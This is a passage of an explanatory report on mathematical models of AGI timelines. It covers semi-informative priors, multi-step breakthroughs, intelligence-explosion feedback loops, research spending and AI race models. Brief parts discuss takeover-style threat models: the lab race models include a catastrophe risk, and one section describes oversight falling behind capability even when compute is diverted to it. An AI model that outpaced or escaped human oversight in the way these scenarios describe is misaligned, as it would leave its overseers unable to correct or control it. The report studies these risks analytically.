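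- **Famous mathematical conjectures.** The research group AI Impacts had found that an open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in a given year. The data were the best of the four and the resemblance to AGI the weakest.

He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a central value of 1 in 300. Sixty-four years of failure lower that central value only to 1 in 364, which gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

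Counting every year since 5000 BC as a failed trial, on the grounds that people have wanted to automate their work since the first cities, lowers the chance by 2036 to about 0.2%. But technology changed very slowly for most of that time. When Davidson weighted each year by world population, economic growth or technological progress, the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 modern ones, and the central estimate fell no further than about 3%.

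His other trial definitions depend on the size of the research effort. In one, a trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total years of work that researchers have put into AI. A field whose workforce grows by a typical 4% a year gets one trial a year, while AI, which he took to be growing at 11%, gets almost three. Percentages make sense if we don't know even roughly how much work AGI needs, as in Cotton-Barratt's box. Davidson notes that diminishing returns to parallel research would not alter these results. This is because, in the limit k·α·g, α multiplies the yearly chance in both AI and the typical field, so it cancels when he uses one to calibrate the other.

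In his compute version, a trial is a percentage increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI systems. He used an OpenAI analysis of image recognition to estimate that a 5% increase in compute was equivalent to a 1% increase in researchers. He also tried assuming an even chance of AGI by the time developers use as much computation on one system as a human brain performs in 30 years, or as much as evolution needed to produce the brain.

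| Trial definition | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Growth in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Growth in compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| Weighted overall | 1% | 8% | 18% |

Unless another date is given, the figures are chances of AGI by the end of 2036. Davidson's central overall estimate started with a weight of 30% on each of the three definitions and 10% on the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then reduced the weight of any version under which AGI would have been very likely by 2020. The same method gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2100, with a range from 5% to 35%.

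These estimates leave out how capable AI systems were and how fast they were improving, which Davidson accepted might be the most important evidence, so he did not offer them as his full opinion. He called his choice of reference classes highly subjective and set the weights by intuition. He also thought the near-term chances were too high, because in 2021 AGI was clearly not about to arrive. Ruling out AGI until the end of 2028 would roughly halve the estimate for 2036.

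He gave more attention to the objection that research is not a series of independent trials. In an alternative model, AGI requires several steps in sequence, so success is very unlikely in the early years. After a few decades, though, the yearly chance of success is within a factor of two of that in his main model, because a forecaster who doesn't know how many steps remain must allow for the possibility that only one does. He had tested only a few such models and did not consider the question settled.

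The report's three academic reviewers proposed many other reference classes. One was ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold, which would lower the estimate because people pursued most of them for centuries and failed. Another was the time from the first conception of a technology to its realisation, such as from Charles Babbage's computer designs to Alan Turing's work. Davidson agreed that other people would have chosen differently and reached somewhat different numbers.

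One commenter on *Grokking Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a forum post that explains the method, argued that AI research has no clear first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability. The gamma version answers the first part of this objection, because it treats effort as continuous and needs no trials, but someone still has to choose a prior for the rate. A commenter on *Report on Semi-Informative Priors for AI Timelines* thought that the forecast was too late. They argued that more people care about the date of AGI as it approaches, and that if their number grows exponentially, the median such person lives one doubling time before AGI arrives. The same argument would predict an early date in any fast-growing field, including fields that later stall.

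The years since 2021 show the drawback of leaving out progress. With a central value of 1 in 300 per calendar year and no AGI by the end of 2026, the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 4.2% to 2.6%, because six of the sixteen years have passed. Yet the time horizons of AI systems grew rapidly over much of those six years, and a model that treats each calendar year as a trial can't take that growth into account.

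Davidson's later work uses the kind of evidence that he set aside in 2021. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a commentary on that work, contrasts a field that moves at a constant rate with one in which early AI systems speed up research a little and later systems do most of the research. If AI systems speed up research in this way, *a* rises over time, and a forecaster who assumes a constant chance per trial will give old failures too much weight.

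## What if several breakthroughs are needed, or each one speeds up the next?

The calculations so far treat AGI as a single breakthrough. But it may take several, and the early ones may produce AI systems that help researchers make the later ones. The case without that help is simpler, so it comes first.

### Several breakthroughs in a row

Suppose a goal takes n breakthroughs that must come one after another, each at the same rate, h. The total time is the sum of n exponential waits, so its mean is n/h. Because the waits are independent, their variances (squared standard deviations) also add, giving n/h². The standard deviation is therefore √n/h, which is 1/√n of the mean.

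The table compares four goals that all take 10 years on average.

| Breakthroughs | Mean wait for each | Standard deviation of the total | Shortest tenth end within | Median | Longest tenth last over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years | 1.1 years | 6.9 years | 23 years |
| 4 | 2.5 years | 5 years | 4.4 years | 9.2 years | 16.7 years |
| 16 | 7.5 months | 2.5 years | 7.0 years | 9.8 years | 13.3 years |
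| 100 | 5 weeks | 1 year | 8.7 years | 10.0 years | 11.3 years |

Luck averages out over many small steps, but less so if one step is much harder than the rest. Three breakthroughs with mean waits of one year and a fourth with a mean of seven years also take 10 years on average, but the standard deviation is 7.2 years, compared with 5 for four equally hard steps. Uncertainty that all the steps share doesn't average out. If a forecaster thinks a hundred-step project is equally likely to take about 5 years or about 20, the large number of steps doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

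A sequence of steps is not memoryless. With four breakthroughs, the chance of finishing in the first year is less than 0.1%, compared with 9.5% for a single breakthrough with the same mean completion time. If outsiders can't see the steps, the chance of success in the coming year rises with each year of failure. Unknown difficulty has the opposite effect, because each year of failure lowers the expected rate.

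Multiplying the budget by m multiplies every wait in a sequence of breakthroughs, and therefore the total time, by m^(−α). At α = 0.5, doubling the budget once cuts the mean from 10 years to 7.1, whether the goal takes one breakthrough or a hundred. If spending instead doubles every year, the median for the four-step goal falls from 9.2 years to 4.1.

If the breakthroughs can come in any order, a laboratory can finish sooner by splitting its budget between all the unsolved problems and moving the money to the remaining ones as each is solved. Suppose there are four problems, and α is 0.5 because researchers crowd each other when they work on the same one. A quarter of the budget then gives each problem half the success rate that the full budget would. The first success comes twice as fast on average, and the mean time to solve all four falls from 10 years to 7. Splitting the budget wouldn't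 help at α = 1, or if α were low only because extra spending drives up salaries.

### Delays that money cannot shorten

Some work takes the same time whatever the budget. Suppose a laboratory expects to wait four years for a breakthrough and must then test it for two years. At α = 0.5, doubling the budget cuts the expected wait to 2.8 years but doesn't shorten the testing, so the mean total falls from 6 years to 4.8. This is a 20% reduction, compared with 29% for the wait alone. A tenfold budget would cut the total by 46% and the wait by 68%, but no budget could bring the total below two years.

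The timing becomes a little more predictable on the larger budget, because the fixed part makes up more of the total. The averages stay the same if the two years are split up, for example into a six-month delay after each of four breakthroughs with mean waits of one year.

### When AI systems do the research

In the model so far, one breakthrough does not affect the rate of the next, but it can if AI systems do the research. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes the usual way to model this, which is to replace the labour of human researchers in Jones's growth equation with the amount of compute multiplied by A.

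In the formula for the breakthrough rate, h = c·I^α·A^(−β), this means putting A in place of I. With the amount of compute held constant, the rate becomes

h = κ·A^(α−β),

where κ is a constant that includes the compute. Each doubling of A now has two effects. Twice as many AI researchers raise the rate by a factor of 2^α, while harder problems lower it by a factor of 2^β. If α is larger than β, the rate rises and the next doubling comes sooner. If they are equal, every doubling takes the same time on average and growth is exponential. If α is smaller, each doubling takes longer than the last. The threshold is therefore α = β, or r = 1.

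The table shows four cases in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months on average.

| α | β | r | Second doubling | First nine doublings | Infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 4.8 months | 54 months | never |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 months | 41 months | never |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 4.1 months | 28 months | 49 months |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 3.4 months | 17 months | 19 months |

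The waits in the last two rows form a shrinking geometric series, so their sum is finite even though the series never ends. This is the mathematical form of an intelligence explosion. Both rows have the same ratio of exponents, but the explosion takes two and a half times as long with the lower exponents. The ratio determines only whether growth accelerates, and how fast it does so depends on the difference, α − β, which the growth data described earlier barely constrain.

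Money still matters here because it buys compute. Doubling the compute at the start multiplies every later rate by 2^α, so the whole explosion takes 2^(−α) times as long, the same factor as for a single breakthrough. This cuts the time from 49 months to 34 in the third row and from 19 months to 7 in the last. These figures assume that AI labour is the only research input. If research also needs compute to run experiments, r is lower, as described earlier.

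Cunningham and colleagues point out that feedback can also run through revenue. Better AI systems earn more money, which pays for more compute. If a doubling of capability multiplies the research budget by 2^δ, the breakthrough rate is proportional to A^(αδ−β), and progress accelerates when αδ > β. A budget that grows faster than capability can therefore make up for a low α, at least until investors stop paying. Cunningham and colleagues expect feedback loops through the whole economy to be slower than the loop inside AI research.

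### An intelligence explosion with random timing

Li and colleagues study a random version of this loop, in which ideas arrive at a rate proportional to A^ε, where ε = α − β, and each idea multiplies A by some factor greater than 1. They prove that if r is above 1, infinitely many ideas arrive in a finite time with probability 1, and that if r is 1 or less, this never happens. Luck therefore affects when an explosion happens in this model, but not whether it does. The result holds for any distribution of idea sizes, provided each size is drawn independently from the same distribution.

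The date is easiest to work out when all ideas are the same size. Let w be the mean wait for the next idea, and let each later mean wait be q times the one before. The total time to the explosion then has

mean = w/(1 − q), and standard deviation = w/√(1 − q²).

In their example, Li and colleagues take ε = 0.39, from the exponents in the last row of the table above, and software that initially doubles every 4.5 months. The smooth equation then reaches infinity after 16.65 months. If progress comes in doublings, w is 4.5 months and q is 2^(−0.39), or 0.76, so the mean time to reach infinity is 19.0 months, with a standard deviation of 7.0 months. The mean is later than in the smooth version because progress speeds up only after each complete doubling.

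| Each idea multiplies capability by | Mean wait for the first idea | Mean time to explosion | Standard deviation | 90% range | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 2 days | 16.7 months | 0.7 months | 15.5–17.9 months | almost none |
| 1.1 | 19 days | 17.0 months | 2.3 months | 13.4–21.0 months | 0.7% |
| 2 | 4.5 months | 19.0 months | 7.0 months | 9.7–31.9 months | 14% |
| 10 | 15 months | 25.2 months | 16.4 months | 6.9–57.0 months | 20% |

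The 1/√n rule helps explain the spread. Although infinitely many doublings precede the explosion, the later ones take so little time that they barely affect the total. Relative to its mean, the time to explosion is about as uncertain as the total of seven waits with equal average lengths. With tenfold jumps instead of doublings, it is about as uncertain as the total of two or three such waits, and the wait for the first jump accounts for 83% of the variance.

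Ideas of varying size make the date harder to predict. Suppose the average time until the explosion is seven times the current mean wait. If all ideas are equally large, the relative spread of that time is 28%, which Li and colleagues show is the smallest possible. The spread is 38% in one case with random sizes that they solve exactly.

Li and colleagues stress that these numbers are not forecasts. The exponents have the weaknesses described earlier, and nobody has measured how large an "idea" is. The mean dates also depend on how we define the same starting speed for two versions. The table gives them the same average growth in the logarithm of capability, so a tenfold jump counts as 3.3 doublings. We could instead match the average percentage growth, so that a tenfold jump (a rise of 900%) counts as nine doublings and has to be much rarer at the start. The mean would then be 27 months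 for doublings and more than eight years for tenfold jumps. The relative spreads would stay the same.

### Why the date stays uncertain

In a sequence of 16 equal steps, the relative uncertainty about the remaining time starts at 25%, then rises to 50% when four steps remain and 100% when one remains. In the explosion model it never changes, because after each idea infinitely many ideas still lie ahead. The waits for them follow the same pattern as before, all shortened by the same factor.

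With doublings, the standard deviation is always 37% of the mean time left, so the uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to the time left to do anything about it. At the start, the time left is 19 months, give or take 7. After five doublings, it is 4.9 months, give or take 1.8.

For this reason, Li and colleagues suggest tying plans to the current doubling time instead of a calendar date. Suppose a government needs 12 months to prepare its response and wants a 95% chance of being ready before the explosion. If progress comes in doublings, the government has to start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. In their illustration, the doubling time begins at 4.5 months, so it would already be too late for a 95% chance of being ready.

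An observer might also be slow to recognise the acceleration. Li and colleagues consider a favourable case, in which the observer sees every idea, knows the starting rate, and knows exactly how fast the rate would rise if the feedback were real. The observer wants at most a 5% chance of mistaking steady growth for acceleration, or the reverse. If each idea adds 1%, reaching that accuracy takes 130 ideas, or 6.6 months on average, and leaves about 10 months before the explosion. If progress comes in doublings, it takes nine doublings, or 17.3 months on average, and leaves only 1.7 months.

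These results all assume that r is known. Li and colleagues also try a broad distribution for r, based on a published 90% range of 0.73 to 2.09. This distribution gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median time to explosion in the smooth model is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance that the explosion takes more than five years and a 7% chance that it takes more than ten. The mean is infinite because r may be only just above 1, which would make progress accelerate extremely slowly. Uncertainty about research productivity can also make the mean wait for a single breakthrough infinite.

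### Delays inside the loop

A new idea helps AI researchers only after someone has built it into a working system. Li and colleagues add a fixed deployment delay, so the current AI workforce depends on past software quality, while the difficulty of finding the next idea depends on current quality. They prove that any delay, however short, prevents capability from reaching infinity in a finite time. During each delay period, research depends on systems whose quality is already fixed, so it can make only finite progress.

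Growth can still be very fast. In the smooth version of the model, with a three-month delay and r = 1.39, the number of times software has doubled eventually grows twofold about every 6.4 months. If software had doubled 20 times by some date, it would have doubled about 40 times half a year later.

Ord reaches a similar conclusion by looking at the "generation time", which is how long AI systems take to produce an improved version. He shows that capability reaches infinity by a certain date only if the improvements add up to infinity and the generation times shrink so quickly that an infinite number of them add up to a finite time. The generation times shrink quickly enough if each is half as long as the last, but not if the nth generation takes 1/n years, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The size of each improvement matters much less. Even an enormous improvement in every generation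 can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly, and if they shrink fast enough, adding 1 to capability each time is sufficient.

Ord illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. The faster computers then double the researchers' speed, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Computing speed reaches infinity after four years.

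Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month. The researchers complete only six doublings in the first four years, but they complete twelve more in the fifth, making computers about 4,000 times faster in that year. This limit turns the explosion into very fast exponential growth.

Ord considers such a minimum very likely. A successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, and a better training process takes months. AI systems can rewrite in seconds the software that manages them, but he expects these improvements to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. He thinks the most plausible course is exponential growth at human speed, then acceleration as AI systems take over the research, then much faster exponential growth, and finally a levelling off as capability nears some limit.

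A minimum time per doubling hardly slows the early stages. If each doubling in the illustration by Li and colleagues also took a month of training that nobody could shorten, the first nine doublings, which make software 512 times as efficient, would take 26 months on average instead of 17. Ord makes the same point about risk. If AI systems made research ten times faster and the speed then stayed constant, a decade of progress would happen every year without any explosion.

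Ord also warns against using a few measurements to judge whether capability will reach infinity. Suppose capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. That is faster than exponential growth, but if the pattern continued, capability would still be finite on every later date. The outcome depends on how progress behaves at all higher levels of capability, which nobody can observe in advance. Some measures could also reach infinity without anything strange happening. For example, a system's average time between mistakes on one kind of task becomes infinite when it stops making them, although it may still be poor at other tasks.

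### Compute diverted to other work

Companies or governments could also weaken the loop by taking AI researchers away from capability research. Li and colleagues find that diverting a constant share only delays the explosion. Diverting half multiplies the time until the explosion by 2^α. Preventing it in their model requires diverting a larger share as the systems improve. At the illustrative exponents, growth slows to exponential if the share reaches 47% when capability is ten times today's level and 85% when it is a thousand times today's level.

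Preventing an explosion in this way would not guarantee that AI systems stayed under control, even if all the diverted researchers worked on oversight. Li and colleagues give an example in which capability grows only exponentially and almost all AI researchers end up working on oversight, but oversight keeps falling further behind because its problems get harder too quickly.

### Tasks that people still do

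The explosion model assumes that AI systems do all of the research. Tadepalli models the period before that, when some research tasks still need people. Those tasks limit overall research progress, because a laboratory needs all kinds of research work and cannot easily replace one kind with another.

The limit on total research output depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. If an unlimited number of AI systems can do half of the tasks, output at Tadepalli's main value of σ = 0.61 can be at most 5.9 times what the human researchers would produce alone. If the AI systems can do 90% of the tasks, the maximum is about 370 times. At σ = 0, these limits are 2 times and 10 times.

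An explosion therefore requires AI systems to improve fast enough in two ways. They have to become more efficient at the tasks they can already do, so that the same computers supply more research. Otherwise, as they learn new tasks, the same computing power has to cover more and more work. They also have to learn new tasks fast enough to keep raising the limit that the tasks left to people place on progress.

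Tadepalli defines a returns ratio for each kind of improvement, and both must exceed 1. The efficiency ratio is 1.07, as given in the earlier comparison of estimates. He estimates the other ratio from the growth in AI time horizons and the lengths of 96 tasks used to measure them. On these figures, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI systems take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. The resulting ratio is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

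Tadepalli then drew each uncertain input at random from its plausible range 200,000 times. The efficiency ratio exceeded 1 in 56% of the draws, the capability ratio in 85%, and both in 49%. He says the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. He has more confidence in the finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because its ratio was the lower of the two in 80% of draws. Even that finding depends on whether 96 benchmark tasks represent AI research well, and the model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments.

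Cunningham and colleagues describe how uneven automation could produce a "growth spurt" instead of a lasting acceleration. Suppose a training process has two compute-heavy parts, and AI systems are good at improving only one. Progress speeds up until that part uses hardly any compute, and then depends on how fast the other part improves. Some improvements also have a low limit. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, perfect optimisation can only make it twice as fast.

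### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues use the same reasoning to estimate whether today's feedback is strong enough to sustain itself without more researchers or compute. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

- **The returns ratio, r.** They set it at 1, their estimate from the growth rates described earlier.
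- **The response of capability to better algorithms.** The index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute is multiplied by e (2.718), and they assume that an equal gain in software efficiency has the same effect.
- **The response of research to capability.** This is the proportional rise in research effort from one extra point on the index, and they have almost no direct evidence for it.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1, which requires the third number to be above 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make the company's research more than about 15% more productive.

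The actual figure comes from comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not shown a clear benefit from AI for engineers. By 2026, Anthropic's own engineers were reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, so the loop had a little over half the strength it needed. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over those 16 points.

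The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. In a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would give only about 4% per point. Engineers' work is also only part of research, so total research output should rise by less than their productivity.

The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on r, which could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.1 based on the estimates of software progress described earlier. If r is 0.4, each point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 40% for the loop to be self-sustaining. If r is 2.1, 7% would be enough, so the loop would already be self-sustaining at the 9% implied by the engineers' reported gains. The conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining therefore holds only if r is below about 1.8 or the engineers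 overstated their gains.

The 9% is also an average since early 2025, and the loop seems to be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They cite a comparison of decisions about AI research in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025.

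A loop below the threshold still makes outside investment more effective. If the loop kept a constant strength of 0.56, the value implied by r = 1 and the fourfold gain, growth in researchers and compute would eventually produce about 2.3 times as much growth in software efficiency as it would without feedback (1/(1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3). At a strength of 0.9, it would produce ten times as much. But if researchers and compute stopped growing, software progress would still slow down.

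## What should a laboratory spend, alone and in a race?

This report has so far taken research spending as given. A laboratory choosing how much to spend has to weigh the cost of the search against the value of the breakthrough. If it has rivals, it must also allow for the chance that one of them makes the breakthrough first.

### One investor and one prize

Suppose a single investor receives a prize worth V on the day of the breakthrough, pays I a year until then, and discounts the future at a yearly rate δ. While the search lasts, the investor pays I a year and collects V at the rate h, so the expected net gain is hV − I a year. The chance that the search is still going after t years is e^(−ht), and discounting shrinks the gain by a further e^(−δt). Adding up over all future time gives the value of the project:

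W = (hV − I)/(δ + h).

One more dollar a year raises the breakthrough rate by αh/I. A breakthrough brings in V but ends the project, which was itself worth W, so the investor's real gain from success is V − W. At the best budget, the last dollar buys exactly one dollar of expected gain, so (αh/I)·(V − W) = 1. Putting in the formula for W and rearranging gives

αhδV/I = δ + (1 − α)h.

Suppose the problem is harder than in the earlier examples, and spending $1 billion a year gives a breakthrough rate of 1% a year (a = 0.01, with I in billions). If α is 0.5 and δ is 10%, a prize of $1 trillion justifies spending about $17 billion a year. The mean wait is then 24 years, and the project is worth $172 billion on the day it starts. A prize of $10 trillion justifies spending about $537 billion a year, with a mean wait of 4.3 years.

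The prize is ten times larger in the second case, but the best budget is 31 times larger. This is because, with a small prize, the wait is so long that discounting removes most of the value of success. The effect weakens as prizes grow. At α = 0.5, the best budget never exceeds δV, which is one year's interest on the prize.

The answer depends heavily on the spending exponent. In the table, the rate at $1 billion a year is 1% in every row.

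| α | Best yearly budget, $1 trillion prize | Mean wait | Best yearly budget, $10 trillion prize | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $4 billion | 65 years | $91 billion | 26 years |
| 0.5 | $17 billion | 24 years | $537 billion | 4.3 years |
| 0.7 | $100 billion | 4 years | $2,007 billion | 6 months |
| 1 | no limit | – | no limit | – |

At α = 1, the expected cost of a breakthrough is the same at any speed, $100 billion in this example. An investor should therefore spend nothing if the prize is smaller than that and as much as possible if it is larger. Nobody can spend without limit, so the last row is best read as a sign that α cannot stay at 1 for very large budgets.

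A higher discount rate can raise or lower the best budget, depending on the prize. If the prize is a fixed $1 trillion, a higher rate makes it worth spending more to get the money sooner, so the best budget rises from $13 billion a year at a rate of 5% to $20 billion at 20%. If the prize is instead a stream of profits of $100 billion a year, as in Loury's patent race, a higher rate also makes the stream worth less, and the best budget falls from $38 billion a year at 5% to under $6 billion at 20%.

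This investor has no reason to change the budget after a failure, because the odds are known and don't depend on past failures. When the difficulty is unknown, failure lowers the investor's estimate of a. If that estimate fell to 0.005 and the investor treated it as certain, the best budget for the $1 trillion prize would fall from $17 billion to under $6 billion.

### What rivals change

When several laboratories search independently for the same breakthrough, their rates of success add up, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the total. Whether rivals make a laboratory spend more or less depends on how it pays for research. In Loury's model, where each firm pays once at the start, more rivals lower the chance that a given payment wins, so each firm invests less. The first success still comes sooner, because the extra firms more than make up for the smaller investments.

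Lee and Wilde reversed the result by having firms pay a running cost until somebody wins. If R is the rivals' combined rate, and we leave out the fixed sum at the start, the project is worth

W = (hV − I)/(δ + h + R).

The best budget still satisfies (αh/I)·(V − W) = 1. Rivals reduce W, the value of continuing the search, so a laboratory gives up less when it succeeds. In the example with a $1 trillion prize, a lone laboratory that succeeds gives up a project worth $172 billion, for a net gain of $828 billion. With three equal rivals, the project is worth only $88 billion, so the net gain rises to $912 billion and the laboratory spends more.

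The table applies both versions to that prize, with the same a, α and δ. The two versions' dollar figures are not comparable, because one is a single payment and the other is a yearly cost.

| Laboratories | Each pays once (Loury) | Mean wait for first success | Each pays yearly (Lee and Wilde) | Mean wait for first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $125 billion | 9.0 years | $17 billion | 24 years |
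| 2 | $112 billion | 4.7 years | $19 billion | 11.5 years |
| 4 | $78 billion | 2.8 years | $21 billion | 5.5 years |
| 10 | $39 billion | 1.6 years | $23 billion | 2.1 years |

AI laboratories spend money both upfront and as they go. A company that builds a data centre commits most of the money before the research starts, as in Loury's model, but it can stop paying for salaries and short computer rentals soon after a rival wins. Rivalry should therefore raise ongoing spending more reliably than upfront spending. In either version, though, the change in each laboratory's spending is small compared with the effect of having more laboratories.

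Reinganum later let rival firms vary their spending over time instead of choosing a single level. If the odds are known, the prize is constant and there is no deadline, a laboratory in Lee and Wilde's race faces the same problem every day and has no reason to change its budget. A deadline or a growing prize would give it a reason to spend different amounts at different times.

Loury also found that racing firms invest more than would be best for them jointly, and this result still holds under Lee and Wilde's change to the payments. Each firm counts its improved chance of winning as a gain, although part of that improvement comes from lowering its rivals' chances. Loury adds that too many firms enter the race. If returns diminish from the first dollar, newcomers can always expect some profit, and if returns increase at first, firms keep entering until the expected profit is gone. These results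 value a breakthrough only by the prize that firms can collect. If it is worth far more to the public than to the winner, firms may spend too little even in a wasteful race.

### When the winner cannot keep the prize

The race models assume that the winner takes everything. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, surveyed the economics of competition and innovation and found that no prediction holds under all conditions. More competition generally strengthens the incentive to innovate if an inventor can exclude imitators. It generally weakens the incentive if rivals can independently find and use the same technology, because each firm then expects a smaller share of the benefit.

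Leaks can greatly reduce research spending. Suppose four laboratories compete for the $1 trillion prize in Lee and Wilde's race, but any discovery leaks at once, so each laboratory earns a quarter of the prize whoever makes it. Each then spends about $0.9 billion a year instead of $21 billion, and the mean wait for a discovery rises from 5.5 years to 27. Real leaks take time, so the laboratory that made the discovery would keep some advantage and spending would fall by less.

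A laboratory's existing profits can also lower its best budget. Gilbert recounts the economist Kenneth Arrow's argument that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer, because the new technology replaces profits the monopolist already has. If the lone laboratory had existing products worth $300 billion that a breakthrough would make obsolete, its net prize would be $700 billion and its best budget would fall from $17 billion to $9 billion. A strong rival weakens this effect, since the laboratory may lose the old profits to the rival anyway.

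Gilbert found some support for the theory in studies of real industries. For new products, the studies provided little evidence that monopoly promotes innovation and some evidence that competition does. But they rarely accounted for all the conditions that should matter under the theory, and none involved a prize as large as AI companies hope for.

### Does splitting the money speed up research?

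The four laboratories in the earlier table together spend $83 billion a year and have a combined breakthrough rate of 18%. A single laboratory spending the same amount would have a rate of only 9%, so in this model, dividing the money among four laboratories is enough to double the speed of research.

In general, if n laboratories share a fixed budget B equally, their combined rate is

n·a·(B/n)^α = n^(1−α)·a·B^α.

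At α = 0.5, splitting the budget equally among four laboratories doubles the rate of breakthroughs, and splitting it among 100 multiplies the rate by ten. A company could then double its rate just by legally dividing itself into four companies. The mistake is to apply the same α to one laboratory and to the whole field without asking where the diminishing returns come from.

The gain is real if the diminishing returns arise inside each organisation. A laboratory may depend on the judgement of one research director or on a few managers who must approve every large experiment. A second laboratory brings its own director and managers, and may pursue an idea that the first one rejected. If the diminishing returns instead arise across the field, because all the laboratories compete for the same researchers and chips or try the same ideas in secret, the gain disappears and the combined rate is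 a·B^α, however many laboratories share the money.

Laboratories' work usually overlaps in part. Suppose that, at any given budget per laboratory, a 1% rise in the number of laboratories lowers each one's rate by e%. If a fixed total budget is split equally among n laboratories, their combined rate is then proportional to n^(1−α−e). At α = 0.5, splitting the budget among four laboratories raises the combined rate by 41% if e is 0.25, leaves it unchanged if e is 0.5, and lowers it if e is higher. Splitting also fails if it leaves each laboratory with too little money for useful experiments.

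The source of the diminishing returns also determines how wasteful a race is. In the table, four laboratories race for the same $1 trillion prize as before, with the same running costs. "Separate" means that each laboratory has its own diminishing returns. "Shared" means that the field's total spending determines the combined rate, and each laboratory's share of that rate equals its share of the spending.

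| Diminishing returns | Behaviour | Total yearly spending | Mean wait | Joint value of the projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Coordinate | $38 billion | 8.1 years | $382 billion |
| Separate | Race | $83 billion | 5.5 years | $351 billion |
| Shared | Coordinate | $17 billion | 24 years | $172 billion |
| Shared | Race | $75 billion | 11.5 years | $62 billion |

Racing destroys 64% of the joint value when returns are shared, because each laboratory's extra spending mostly takes chances of winning from the others, but only 8% when returns are separate. The leading AI laboratories hire from the same small group of researchers and build broadly similar systems, which suggests that much of the diminishing return is shared. Nobody has measured how much, so forecasters who add up the laboratories' rates should say which case they assume.

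### AI races in which the disaster is random

Most of the 2026 papers on AI races study a different question, which is how fast competing firms will go. The random event in their models is a disaster, whereas in the models of Loury and of Lee and Wilde it is the breakthrough.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a laboratory's research share determines when it reaches each level of capability. Only the catastrophe happens by chance, and after it no laboratory can profit. Each laboratory gains from finishing earlier, partly because that improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but bears only part of the danger its speed adds. Three racing laboratories get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set their research share to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 4% chance of catastrophe.

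Gan, who wrote the paper, attributes most of the gap to the contest for the prize. That conclusion depends on how sensitive the prize is to speed. Discounting and shared danger alone could not explain an 18-month race in the model, so Gan set the sensitivity just high enough to produce one. Both the 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario, and at a 25% chance of catastrophe the contest matters less. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, so they would all slow to the coordinated pace. Imitation also removes the reward for speed in the spending model above, but there it only delays a valuable breakthrough, whereas Gan's model includes a danger that makes delay worthwhile.

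The disaster is again the only random event in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, and the chance of disaster depends on how far the leader's capability exceeds a steadily rising safety threshold. At low risk, both firms race. At high risk, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one firm would do better by changing its plan, and the firms can sustain a slower pace. At intermediate risk, racing and the slower pace are both equilibria, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. A delay before firms can see each other's internal progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival responds.

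*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, gives firms less freedom, because technology advances at a fixed speed until a firm stops for good. The risk of a random disaster stays the same or rises as the technology advances. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a certain level of technology. If they find out too slowly, each may keep going because its rival would not follow it in stopping soon enough to make stopping worthwhile. If both keep going, a disaster is eventually certain. Neither this model nor *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a cost of development, so neither can be used to work out what a laboratory should spend.

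The earlier race model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues is closer to the patent races, since chance affects when a firm reaches AGI. At the other extreme, *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) has no random breakthroughs or disasters. Two economic blocs compete in technology, in how widely they use it, and in hardware. The starting gap and the strength of the feedback between these three areas determine the outcome. Nobody knows how strong the feedback is, so Sytsma runs thousands of simulations with different strengths, and the spread of results reflects that uncertainty rather than chance.

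In some simulations, copying and slow investment close the gap between the blocs. In others, a modest lead keeps growing, even if AI systems never improve themselves, because the leader's profits pay for more hardware or wider use produces better technology. A follower gains more by acting while the gap is small. In the spending problem, V may therefore depend on how early and by how much a laboratory wins. Sytsma assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that nobody loses control of it, so the simulations include the economic feedback but omit the danger that is central to the other models.

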